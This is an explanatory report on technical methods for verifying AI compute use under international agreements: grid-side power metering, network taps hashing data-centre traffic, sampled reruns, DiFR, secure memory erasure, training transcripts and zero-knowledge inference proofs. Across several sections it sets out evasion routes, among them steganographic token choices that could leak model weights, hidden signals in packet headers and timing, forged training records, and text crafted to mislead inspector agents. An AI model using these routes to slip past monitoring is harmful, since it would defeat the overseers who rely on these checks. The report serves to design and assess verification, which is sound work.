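Public measurements from real sites are far too coarse for the simulated detector, which needs a reading every half second. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* analysed half-hourly electricity use at 96 British data centre sites and found that use rose during training runs.

Researchers disagree about what a faster power meter could show from outside a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s has no distinctive power signature. That is true of the size of its load, but Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, argues that fast meters could distinguish training from inference by the rhythm of its power use, even on the lines that supply a site. Data from the Caltech campus suggest that such meters are sensitive enough to register the roughly 26 kW increase when a group of 16 chips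 switches on, though other equipment can cause a jump of that size too.

The most useful next experiment would be to record a real training run on many chips with an outside meter, alongside ordinary customer traffic. Kimpson and colleagues have planned such an experiment but don't yet have the hardware.

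## Recording a data centre's traffic and recomputing samples of it

A power reading can suggest that a chip is doing inference, but it can't identify the model or show that the operator's logs are accurate. To check both, a verifier can fingerprint the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, later pick a random sample of it, and rerun that work to see whether the results match. A network tap takes the fingerprints by sitting on a cable and copying or hashing the data that passes through. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data centre, which is harder to do with monitoring built into the chips. Cankaya wrote or co-wrote several of the main designs for such a system, so they have had less independent scrutiny than the number of papers suggests.

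### One request from arrival to audit

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* follows a single request through the whole procedure:

1. A customer's request reaches the AI servers through a tapped cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way.
2. The tap calculates a hash of each group of data packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. Each hash is a commitment, so the operator can't change the data unnoticed later, and the verifier can't read the data from it.
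3. The operator stores the data itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which requests.
4. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator enters the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre, together with details of how its chips ran the model.
5. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes, run the request again and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check whether the rules allow that model and that use.
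6. If the computers agree, the facility releases a result in a form that both sides accepted in advance. When nothing is wrong, this can be just a list of the hashes it checked.

The operator commits to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't tidy up only those.

The facility contains at least three sets of computers. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different set, and nothing leaves the facility unless all three sets produce the same result. Each party can rerun a large model on ordinary AI chips that it doesn't fully trust. A small, simple computer gives those chips the request but withholds the recorded answer, so a tampered chip can't copy it.

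An operator who can't produce data matching a chosen hash fails the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because a technical fault could also cause the difference.

### The gateway and its optical splitters

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) designs the tap as a gateway on the links between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming internet traffic, so it can hash readable data. The links between the chips carry far more data and would cost more to tap.

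An operator could hide messages outside the hashed content, either in packet header fields that the sender can fill in freely or in the gaps between packets. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random values, it could hide a message in them too, so each side's device commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the values.

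The verifier needs to be sure that the hashes are correct, while the operator needs to be sure that nothing except hashes gets out. The gateway meets both needs with optical splitters, which are pieces of glass fibre that divide a light signal into two copies:

- The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything this processor sends, and the operator calculates the same hashes from its own data to confirm that they match.
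- The verifier's processor could still leak information through tiny changes in timing. The operator therefore supplies a second device that resends the hashes at its own pace.
- That device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter lets the verifier compare what came out with what went in.

The only processors each side has to trust are its own. The parts that both must trust are made of glass, which an inspector can examine under a microscope, so two rival states would find it much easier to agree on them than on a chip.

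The two sides also have to decide how much data each hash covers. If one hash covered a month of traffic, the facility would have to rerun the whole month to check it. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could read the model's answer, because a typical model has only about 200,000 possible tokens and the verifier could hash them all in advance. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that covering 100 packets with each hash prevents this.

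Storage looks affordable. If 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging, the operator has to keep

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB a second,

or about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Storing the text without its packaging would need much less space.

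Nobody has built the gateway. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, while the example above needs 320,000. Other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100,000 megabits a second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

The design assumes that guards and sensors have already closed off every other route for data to leave the building, including radio signals and power lines. It doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, and it leaves the recomputation to someone else. It also doesn't stop hidden work inside the data centre, although it makes the results hard to get out.

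### What the whole system may cost

Cankaya's overview sets requirements for a complete system built around such taps. It should work with existing AI chips, and suppliers should be able to deliver it in weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $5 billion of hardware, those limits are $500 million and $50 million.

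These are targets based on what Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept, and no one has yet priced a full system. The storage estimate fits within 1%, but it covers only the drives, and guards, shielding and the sealed facility would add to the cost. The facility could be as small as three server racks, because it needs to rerun only a small sample.

### How many records to check

The design assumes an operator who will cheat only if it can stay hidden. A small sample can be enough, because the verifier needs to catch such an operator only once.

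Suppose that a share p of the records is false. A record chosen at random is then genuine with probability 1 − p. If the verifier picks k records independently, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks 3,200, this gives

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.

| Records checked | 1% are false | 0.1% are false | 0.01% are false |
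|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a busier data centre doesn't need a larger sample. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work equals the output of 100 chips. At 40% utilisation, 100 chips would need about 79 years to complete 10^26 operations, so cheating on that scale would hardly help with a large training run.

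The reruns are cheap too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, takes an average request of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time. Rerunning 3,200 requests then takes

2 × 10^11 × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations,

which one H100 could finish in under three hours.

The 96% chance of detection depends on how the verifier draws the sample. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and Cankaya's 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64. If a cheater falsified whole batches, the verifier would be making only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detecting a cheater who falsified 0.1% of requests would fall to about 5%. Drawing one request from each of 3,200 different batches avoids this.

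The formula also assumes that each check gives the right answer, which is difficult when honest reruns don't match exactly.

### Why the same model can give different answers

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

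AI chips do billions of such additions in parallel. The order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests in the batch, and that number changes from moment to moment with customer demand. The differences in the results are usually tiny. However, a model chooses each token by scoring every candidate, and *MarginGate* (2026) explains that when the top two scores nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can change which token is chosen. The model then bases the rest of its answer on that different token.

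*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different answers. A verifier who required the recomputed text to match exactly would therefore accuse many honest operators.

### How DiFR compares an answer with the declared model

DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") measures how far the recorded answer departs from what the declared model would have written, rather than checking whether the two are identical.

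In ordinary use, chatbots choose their words with some deliberate randomness. The software adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total:

total = score + T × random number.

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who has the seed can generate the same ones. Any remaining differences should come from rounding or cheating.

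The verifier gives the model the whole recorded conversation at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it again. For each token, the verifier then calculates

gap = highest total − total of the recorded token.

If the token with the highest total in the verifier's recomputation scores 5.30 and the recorded token scores 5.29, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the recorded token scores 3.10, the gap is 2.20, which is suspicious. When operators are honest, more than 98% of tokens match, so their gap is zero. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with those from honest runs.

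Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. One of the violations they tested was quantization, storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. After 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished a 4-bit version from the declared 16-bit one with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

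Detection was worse when the verifier's hardware differed from the operator's. On the 30-billion-weight model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0 at a false alarm rate of 1%. Performance recovered when the verifier used the same kind of chip and software as the operator.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But it doesn't check how the operator chose the tokens, so the operator could write its own text, run the model on it and hand over a valid fingerprint.

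These results are strong evidence that DiFR can catch an operator who consistently runs the wrong model, but much weaker evidence that it can find a few false records among many. With a false alarm rate of 1% per record, 3,200 checks of an honest operator would produce about 32 false alarms. If 0.1% of records were false, a sample of that size would contain only about three false records. Averaging over more records reduces false alarms, but it also dilutes the effect of the few false records on the average.

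The tolerance for rounding also leaves room for hidden messages. When two tokens are both acceptable, an operator can choose between them to send a signal. Cankaya and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Roy Rinberg and others, estimate that even with careful recomputation about 0.1 bits per token could get through. For 200,000 busy chips, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

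enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak they find in their design.

### Reproducing every digit

A more recent approach removes the tolerance. Cankaya ran models repeatedly on several types of Nvidia chip and found that most of the apparent randomness disappears when the conditions are the same. A verifier could reproduce the results to the last bit if it knew the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator had split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the operator has to log only one extra whole number per step.

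The exceptions were a few software routines in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and operators would have to avoid these routines.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-weight model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore check the work without owning or trusting the operator's kind of chip. The program would need about 30 ordinary server processors to rerun 3,200 requests a day, or more if imitating the rounding slows it more than tenfold.

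With exact reruns, each check gives a pass or fail, as the sampling formula requires. But the program has not yet reproduced a model anywhere near frontier size, or one with the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of things to record, including the state of the software's caches and the order of requests, and warns that even a full record doesn't guarantee an exact match. In the comments on Cankaya's overview, one reader objected that any software update could break exact reruns. After Cankaya replied that inference software is usually deterministic already, the reader accepted that this is less of a burden for inference than for training.

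Exact reruns could also reveal undeclared work. If an operator slips extra requests into a batch, the larger batch can change the order of the additions, so a rerun at the declared size wouldn't match. But Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected the results when the chips were processing a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt in the usage data the paper cites has about 5,400. Results were more sensitive to batch size while the model was generating its answer.

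Some newer software gives the same result at any batch size. DeepSeek reports that its version loses very little speed, while an earlier one lost about 20%. Getting the same result at any batch size makes honest reruns simpler, but it also removes the difference in results that would expose the extra requests.

### Work that never crosses the tap

A job that sends nothing through the tap leaves no record to rerun, so even exact reruns can't rule out hidden work. The job's results could still leave by another route. Cankaya thinks hidden signals through radio, sound and power lines can realistically be kept below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminated. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send, but a short message, such as which of several experiments worked best, would take less than a second.

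A proof of secure erasure limits what a machine can keep in memory. The verifier fills the memory with random numbers and then asks for some of them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a machine that has stored them all has no room for anything else. This also erases any half-trained model in memory, though the operator may have a copy elsewhere. Afterwards the operator loads only approved weights.

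A cheater could store the random numbers on another machine and fetch them when the verifier asks. The verifier can prevent this by setting a deadline too short for the fetch. A machine reads its own memory in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. That gap should be measurable with the right equipment, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

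Wiping is also slow. Cankaya's overview estimates that, for a group of a few hundred chips, wiping the working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping the solid-state drives would take hours. A 30-minute wipe once a day would take up 2% of the chips' time, but once an hour it would take up half. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping every few minutes, which would need a much faster method. The same post suggests requiring proof that more than 95% of the chips' computation went to work the verifier can account for. At a site with 100,000 chips, that could still leave almost 5,000 for hidden work.

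Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early experiments on a tray of H200 chips. The company wants a wipe to take minutes, but found that users can't see the details of the hardware's memory, which makes it hard to be sure that every part has been overwritten. According to one outside reading of its results, a full wipe of a rack would take about 24 hours and leave more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the drives out of the rack would probably solve much of that problem. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed at a workshop in May 2026 that verification be built on memory checks and secure erasure, partly because they might not require changes to data centre hardware.

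### Approved models put to forbidden uses

A rerun can confirm that an approved model produced an answer, but not whether the rules allowed the question. If someone uses the model to plan a cyberattack, the rerun will still match the recorded answer. Cankaya considers this kind of violation the hardest to detect.

To find it, a person or program has to read the text. Cankaya suggests "inspector agents", AI models that work inside the sealed facility and report only a verdict. In one such protocol, the inspector can answer only true, false, unsure or error, which limits how much private information gets out. The operator has to keep its records, so a verifier can later re-examine them with better software and may catch cheating that earlier inspectors missed.

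Inspectors will make mistakes, and the text they read may contain instructions meant to mislead them. If they screened a million harmless records a day and wrongly flagged 0.1%, they would raise 1,000 false alarms. Two commenters on the overview argued that a cheater could hide among these false alarms until the verifier stopped taking them seriously. This is a serious weakness that exact reruns do not fix. Cryptographic proofs might one day replace the sealed facility, but a proof that a model ran correctly would not fix it either.

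### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two groups are trying parts of this on real hardware. One of them, Amodo, said shortly after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026 that it was building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. It is working separately on packet hashing, tap design and memory wipes.

Lucid Computing's testbed uses racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. The government-funded team that tries to defeat the equipment has the final say over the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. The testbed therefore provides better evidence about evasion than a test designed by the equipment's builders.

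Amodo's description of the two projects gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or effects on speed. Both projects use server racks at sites where the operator cooperates, so they can test the taps and the reruns but not whether guards and sensors could stop an owner who wants to get data out of the building.

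## Checking that a training run was the one declared

Rerunning a sample of requests can show which model answered them, but not how the developer made that model. Enforcing a rule that caps training runs or bans certain data requires checking what data, code and amount of computation went into the model. Repeating the training would take as much computation as the original run, so researchers have looked for records that a verifier can check in part and a developer can't easily forge. Such checks work on small models, but nobody has shown that they would stop a government willing to spend heavily on a forgery.

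### Snapshots that the developer must explain

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using the model's own weights as evidence. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, and that piece changes with every update. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy the piece to the operator's storage and save a hash of it that the operator can't alter. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

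Inspectors later pick chips at random, confirm each chip's serial number, check for tampering and read the snapshot hashes. The developer must then supply a record of a training run that accounts for each snapshot. A false record is very unlikely to match by accident, since each snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers.

Older chips may lack the security features this needs. Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was being used for training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, which a cheater could exploit. Researchers have since tested detectors that use power and telemetry data, which might reduce this problem.

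### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations over a year. At full speed, 314 chips would be enough, so a randomly chosen chip would have a 0.314% chance of being one of them.

That chip must also have taken a snapshot. Shavit assumes one every ten days on average, which gives each chip a 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, chance of taking at least one in 30 days. A single inspection then finds evidence with probability

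0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00298.

For a 90% chance of finding evidence at least once, the inspectors need

log(1 − 0.90) / log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 inspections over the year.

Shavit's results for other cases show how much depends on the size of the run:

| Size of hidden run (operations) | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
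| 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

By the same formula, catching a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, which may now be enough for a frontier model, would take about 250 inspections at the site with 100,000 chips. Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch runs of about 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million faster chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

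A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run broke a limit, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A verifier can correct for this by planning inspections as if the limit were half the legal one, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. The sampling also depends on a complete list of the developer's chips.

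### What the record contains

Shavit calls the record a training transcript. Checking one would go roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings and the order of the data.
2. The developer generates the starting weights from a short random seed, so the verifier can generate them again.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and commits to it. A checkpoint contains all the weights and the optimizer's state, which are running totals that affect the next update.
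4. The verifier picks segments of the run at random. Each segment lies between two neighbouring checkpoints.
5. On machines that both sides trust, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
6. If the segments match, programs on the same machines check the rule itself, for example by adding up the operations or searching the data for banned material. Only the verdict leaves.

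The first step makes forgery harder because the developer doesn't yet know what the weights will become or when the chips will take snapshots. The second stops a developer from presenting a partly trained model as untrained, which would let the developer report one long run as several short ones.

As with inference, rounding differences can keep an honest rerun from matching exactly, and in training they build up from one update to the next. The verifier therefore has to accept a small gap between the rerun's weights and the recorded checkpoint. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved a distance of 100 and the rerun ends 0.1 away from the checkpoint, the gap is 0.1%. The verifier sets the allowed gap by rerunning segments known to be honest.

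### Forged records

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues introduced the idea of retraining segments of a training run to settle who owns a model. The real trainer has the run's checkpoints, which someone who stole only the finished model would lack. Jia and colleagues defined a forgery as a training record that takes less computation to produce than honest training. Nguyen and colleagues note that later researchers constructed such forgeries.

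A government hiding a training run would be a harder opponent than a thief, because it has the true record to work from and might pay for the run twice to keep it secret. Shavit therefore set the stricter goal of making forgery impractical even for someone who spends more than the original training cost. No method met that goal in 2023. The verifier does have one advantage, which is that the developer must commit to the record before learning how it will be tested. A verifier could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods.

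In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed another test, called proof of training data. A language model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so a checkpoint should do better than expected on the data that the record places just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that signs that the declared data was used don't rule out additional, undeclared data. In their experiments, the method couldn't reliably detect added examples.

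### Tests on real training runs

Liu and Sharma's own method runs a monitoring program alongside the training program. For every update, the monitor records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so an undeclared update in between would cause a mismatch. The monitor also replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared code and data produced the recorded change.

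Because hashing all the weights directly at every step would be slow, the monitor multiplies them by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result. A cheater could look for changes that leave this result the same, but such changes have to alter many weights, which makes them more likely to be detected in a replay.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It almost always detected when data had been substituted, added or removed in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. A 19% increase would extend the 29-day run in the earlier example to about 35 days. Shavit thought that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

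The monitor runs on the trainer's own machines, and the version Liu and Sharma tested assumes that the trainer can't copy or alter the monitor's protected code. That may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what they built the monitor for. But it is a weak basis for a treaty, because a state could spend months reverse-engineering the program.

Nguyen and colleagues also designed their system for scientists checking each other's work. One part looks for odd statistics in the updates, and another retrains random segments of the run. They tested the system in 2,700 runs on networks with only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, where it wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. The statistical check exposed some kinds of tampering, but only retraining caught invented runs that reused genuine statistics.

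The whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trains its own reference model. Nobody could do that for every frontier model. Retraining the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, so that is the part worth scaling up.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for trusted machines, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference. Training takes far more computation, and each step depends on the ones before it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a less demanding kind of proof, which shows only that the finished weights reach a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) provides a proof of this kind for language models. Such a proof can't show which data produced the weights or how much computation the training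 took, so it can't replace a training record.

### How much of the run to repeat

The sampling formula for inference also works for training. If 1% of the segments are false, a verifier who checks 299 segments has a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The amount of work depends on the length of the segments.

The table assumes a run of 10^26 operations, checkpoints of 10 terabytes each (Shavit says only that a checkpoint may need terabytes), and a verifier with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. It uses the earlier price of €500 for a 28-terabyte drive.

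| Segments in the run | Share repeated by 299 checks | Time on 1,000 H100s | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 865 days | €0.2 million |
| 10,000 | 3% | 87 days | €1.8 million |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 9 days | €18 million |

Shorter segments reduce computation but need more storage. Even in the bottom row, the verifier needs a sizeable cluster that both sides trust, whereas one H100 could rerun 3,200 chatbot requests in a few hours. Nguyen and colleagues cut storage 5- to 17-fold by sampling segments to check after each pass through the data and letting the trainer delete the rest. But if the total number of checks is fixed, the trainer can work out how many remain. Their formula for the detection rate assumes that the trainer doesn't learn which segments were chosen until it has committed to the whole run.

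The 95% figure also assumes that the false work is spread out. If it were all in one of 10,000 segments, 299 random checks would have only a 3% chance of finding it. A verifier could also compare how far the weights moved in each segment and check the largest jumps, since a week of undeclared training would probably cause an unusually large jump.

Missing 1% of a training run hardly matters when checking a cap on computation, but it may matter a great deal when checking a rule about data. Liu and Sharma cite research by Souly and colleagues which found that the number of examples needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow, so the examples a verifier has to find make up a smaller and smaller share of the data.

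A genuine record can also understate how much computation the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that chips often repeat operations to save memory. A declared run of 10^25 operations might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier who attributes the difference to repetition without checking could miss up to 5 × 10^24 operations used for something else. Rerunning a few segments with the developer's exact settings should show how much repetition the run needed.

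### Reinforcement learning

A developer can fix the data and their order before an ordinary pretraining run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training data during the run. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also spends most of its running time generating the model's attempts rather than updating the model, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training. If generation took 70% of the time, a verifier who reran every update perfectly would still have checked only 30% of the run.

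A developer could instead commit first to the current weights, then to the attempts and their scores, and then to the updated weights. For each sampled step, the verifier would check that the current weights produced the attempts, that the declared scoring program gave those scores, and that the update followed from the attempts and scores. The methods for rerunning inference could handle the first check, but developers often use shortcuts to speed up generation, and some shortcuts change what the model writes. *What Broke & Why* recommends testing for such changes because they can also spoil the training. Without those tests, a verifier might not know whether a mismatch came from carelessness or dishonesty.

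Attempts that involve a website or another program are even harder to check, because the outside system may respond differently the next time. Liu and Sharma's certificates cover only the updates, and no one seems to have published a test of checking a complete reinforcement learning run.

### Synthetic data, distillation and many small runs

A training record can show what text a model learned from without showing who or what wrote it. If another model wrote the text, the computation behind that model isn't included in the compute total. A developer could stay under a compute cap by training a small model on the outputs of a much larger one (distillation). To detect this, the verifier needs records that link training data to the inference jobs that produced it, like the entries in Dean and Larsen's proposed compute log. Those links will be missing if the outputs came from another company's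 model.

Developers build models through a series of runs, many of which start from an earlier model. Requiring every run to start from random weights would prohibit ordinary fine-tuning. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) instead lets a training plan name the weights of an earlier run as its starting point. A verifier could then trace the chain of runs back and add up their computation, as long as no run is missing.

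Shavit's scheme requires records of small experiments too. A snapshot of one chip doesn't reveal the size of the run it came from, so the developer must be able to explain every run on an inspected chip. A company that runs thousands of experiments would have to keep thousands of records. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by letting scientists experiment freely and submit only the run they want checked. That works for a scientific paper, but not for enforcing a cap on research compute, which has to count those experiments.

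### How long it would take

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each part would be and how long it would take to develop:

| Part | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of training records | High | Under 1 year |
| Checkable random starting weights | High | Under 1 year |
| Proof that a record is genuine | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Retraining of segments | Medium | 1–5 years |
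| Weight snapshots on chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

These are rough estimates for pretraining from November 2024. The times may be too short for the proof, since Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well it resists cheating. It may be impossible to know that only one record fits a given set of weights. Governments that couldn't wait could let inspectors read the developer's code, though this would expose the developer's secrets.

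Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion even though they assumed that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small sites. Their report describes checks at three stages. Before a run, a verifier can examine the plan and withhold a licence that unlocks the chips. During the run, it can test the unfinished model for dangerous abilities, but only with quick automated tests. After the run, it has the most evidence and time, but a forbidden model may already exist.

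They consider fine-tuning harder to control because it needs so little computation. One option is to keep every copy of a model at a few monitored sites, but that isn't possible for open-weight models.

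## Cryptographic proofs of which model ran

Even a perfect training record doesn't show that the recorded weights produced a particular answer. Recomputing the answer can show this, but only if someone the verifier trusts has the weights. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else, so a provider can use one to prove which weights produced an answer while keeping them secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, an open-source prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion weights. Proving every answer would still be far too expensive, but proving a random sample may now be affordable.

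### A model as a chain of steps

A language model passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and then applies a few other operations, such as rounding. To prove that the committed model produced an answer, the provider has to show that it used the committed weights, computed each step correctly, and fed each step's results into the next.

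*NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately. Each proof includes a hash of the layer's input and another of its output. The verifier checks that each layer's output hash matches the next layer's input hash, so a cheater can't combine valid proofs from different runs.

Proof systems like this one work well for addition and multiplication but poorly for operations such as exponentials. NANOZK replaces those operations with tables of precalculated results, and the provider proves that each result it used is in the table. The tables use inputs rounded to 16 bits. In tests on three models with up to 1.1 billion weights, this rounding left a standard measure of text prediction unchanged to two decimal places.

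### Checking one multiplication

Most of the arithmetic is multiplying tables of numbers (matrices), and a verifier can check such a product without recalculating it. Suppose the weights W have rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the input X has rows (1, 5) and (2, 0). The provider says the product Y = WX has rows (4, 10) and (11, 15).

The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 7), and multiplies both sides by them:

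Yr = (4 × 3 + 10 × 7, 11 × 3 + 15 × 7) = (82, 138)

Xr = (1 × 3 + 5 × 7, 2 × 3 + 0 × 7) = (38, 6)

W(Xr) = (2 × 38 + 1 × 6, 3 × 38 + 4 × 6) = (82, 138).

The results match. If the provider had changed the 15 to 16, Yr would have been (82, 145), and the check would have failed.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the usual way takes n^3 multiplications, while the check takes 3n^2. With n = 5,000, the full calculation takes 125 billion multiplications, about 1,700 times the check's 75 million. A false product passes only if the random numbers cancel the error exactly. If the verifier draws each number from two billion possibilities, the chance of this is at most one in two billion.

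The provider must commit to Y before it learns r. If it knew that r was (3, 7), it could replace the second row of Y with (18, 12), which also gives 138.

### Hiding the weights

The verifier in this example still needs W. A verifier can check an ordinary hash only by seeing all the weights, so a provider that wants to keep W secret needs a different kind of commitment. The provider encodes the weights in a form that lets it prove facts about them later, and publishes a fingerprint of the encoded version.

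The proof then uses more random numbers to reduce the claim about the whole multiplication to a claim about a few numbers, including a random weighted sum of all the weights. The provider proves that this sum agrees with the commitment, and adds random values to the calculation so that the proof reveals no secret information.

The two sides can avoid exchanging messages for each check if the provider derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. The provider can't predict that hash before making the commitments. The result is a single file, called a zkSNARK, that anyone can check.

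Some proof systems start from a secret that someone must generate and then destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Rival states would struggle to agree on who should do this. NANOZK needs no such secret, and neither does the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025), which combines proofs recursively. FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects these proofs to withstand quantum computers.

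### From a request to a FlashProve proof

FlashProve separates answering from proving, so customers don't have to wait for a proof:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes the commitment. This takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. It answers customers as usual and keeps a full record of each request.
3. Separate hardware later repeats the calculation from the record and produces the proof.
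4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The provider proves only the computation that used these weights, and that the model selected the right experts (groups of weights), without revealing which ones. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, also never reads the inactive experts.

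A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

In the main test, each proof checked only the first token after the prompt, confirming that it was the model's highest-scoring choice. Citing the technical report, 孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that checking every token in a reply took no measurably longer. Most chatbots are designed to pick tokens partly at random, sometimes choosing lower-scoring ones, so their providers would also have to prove how they made each random choice.

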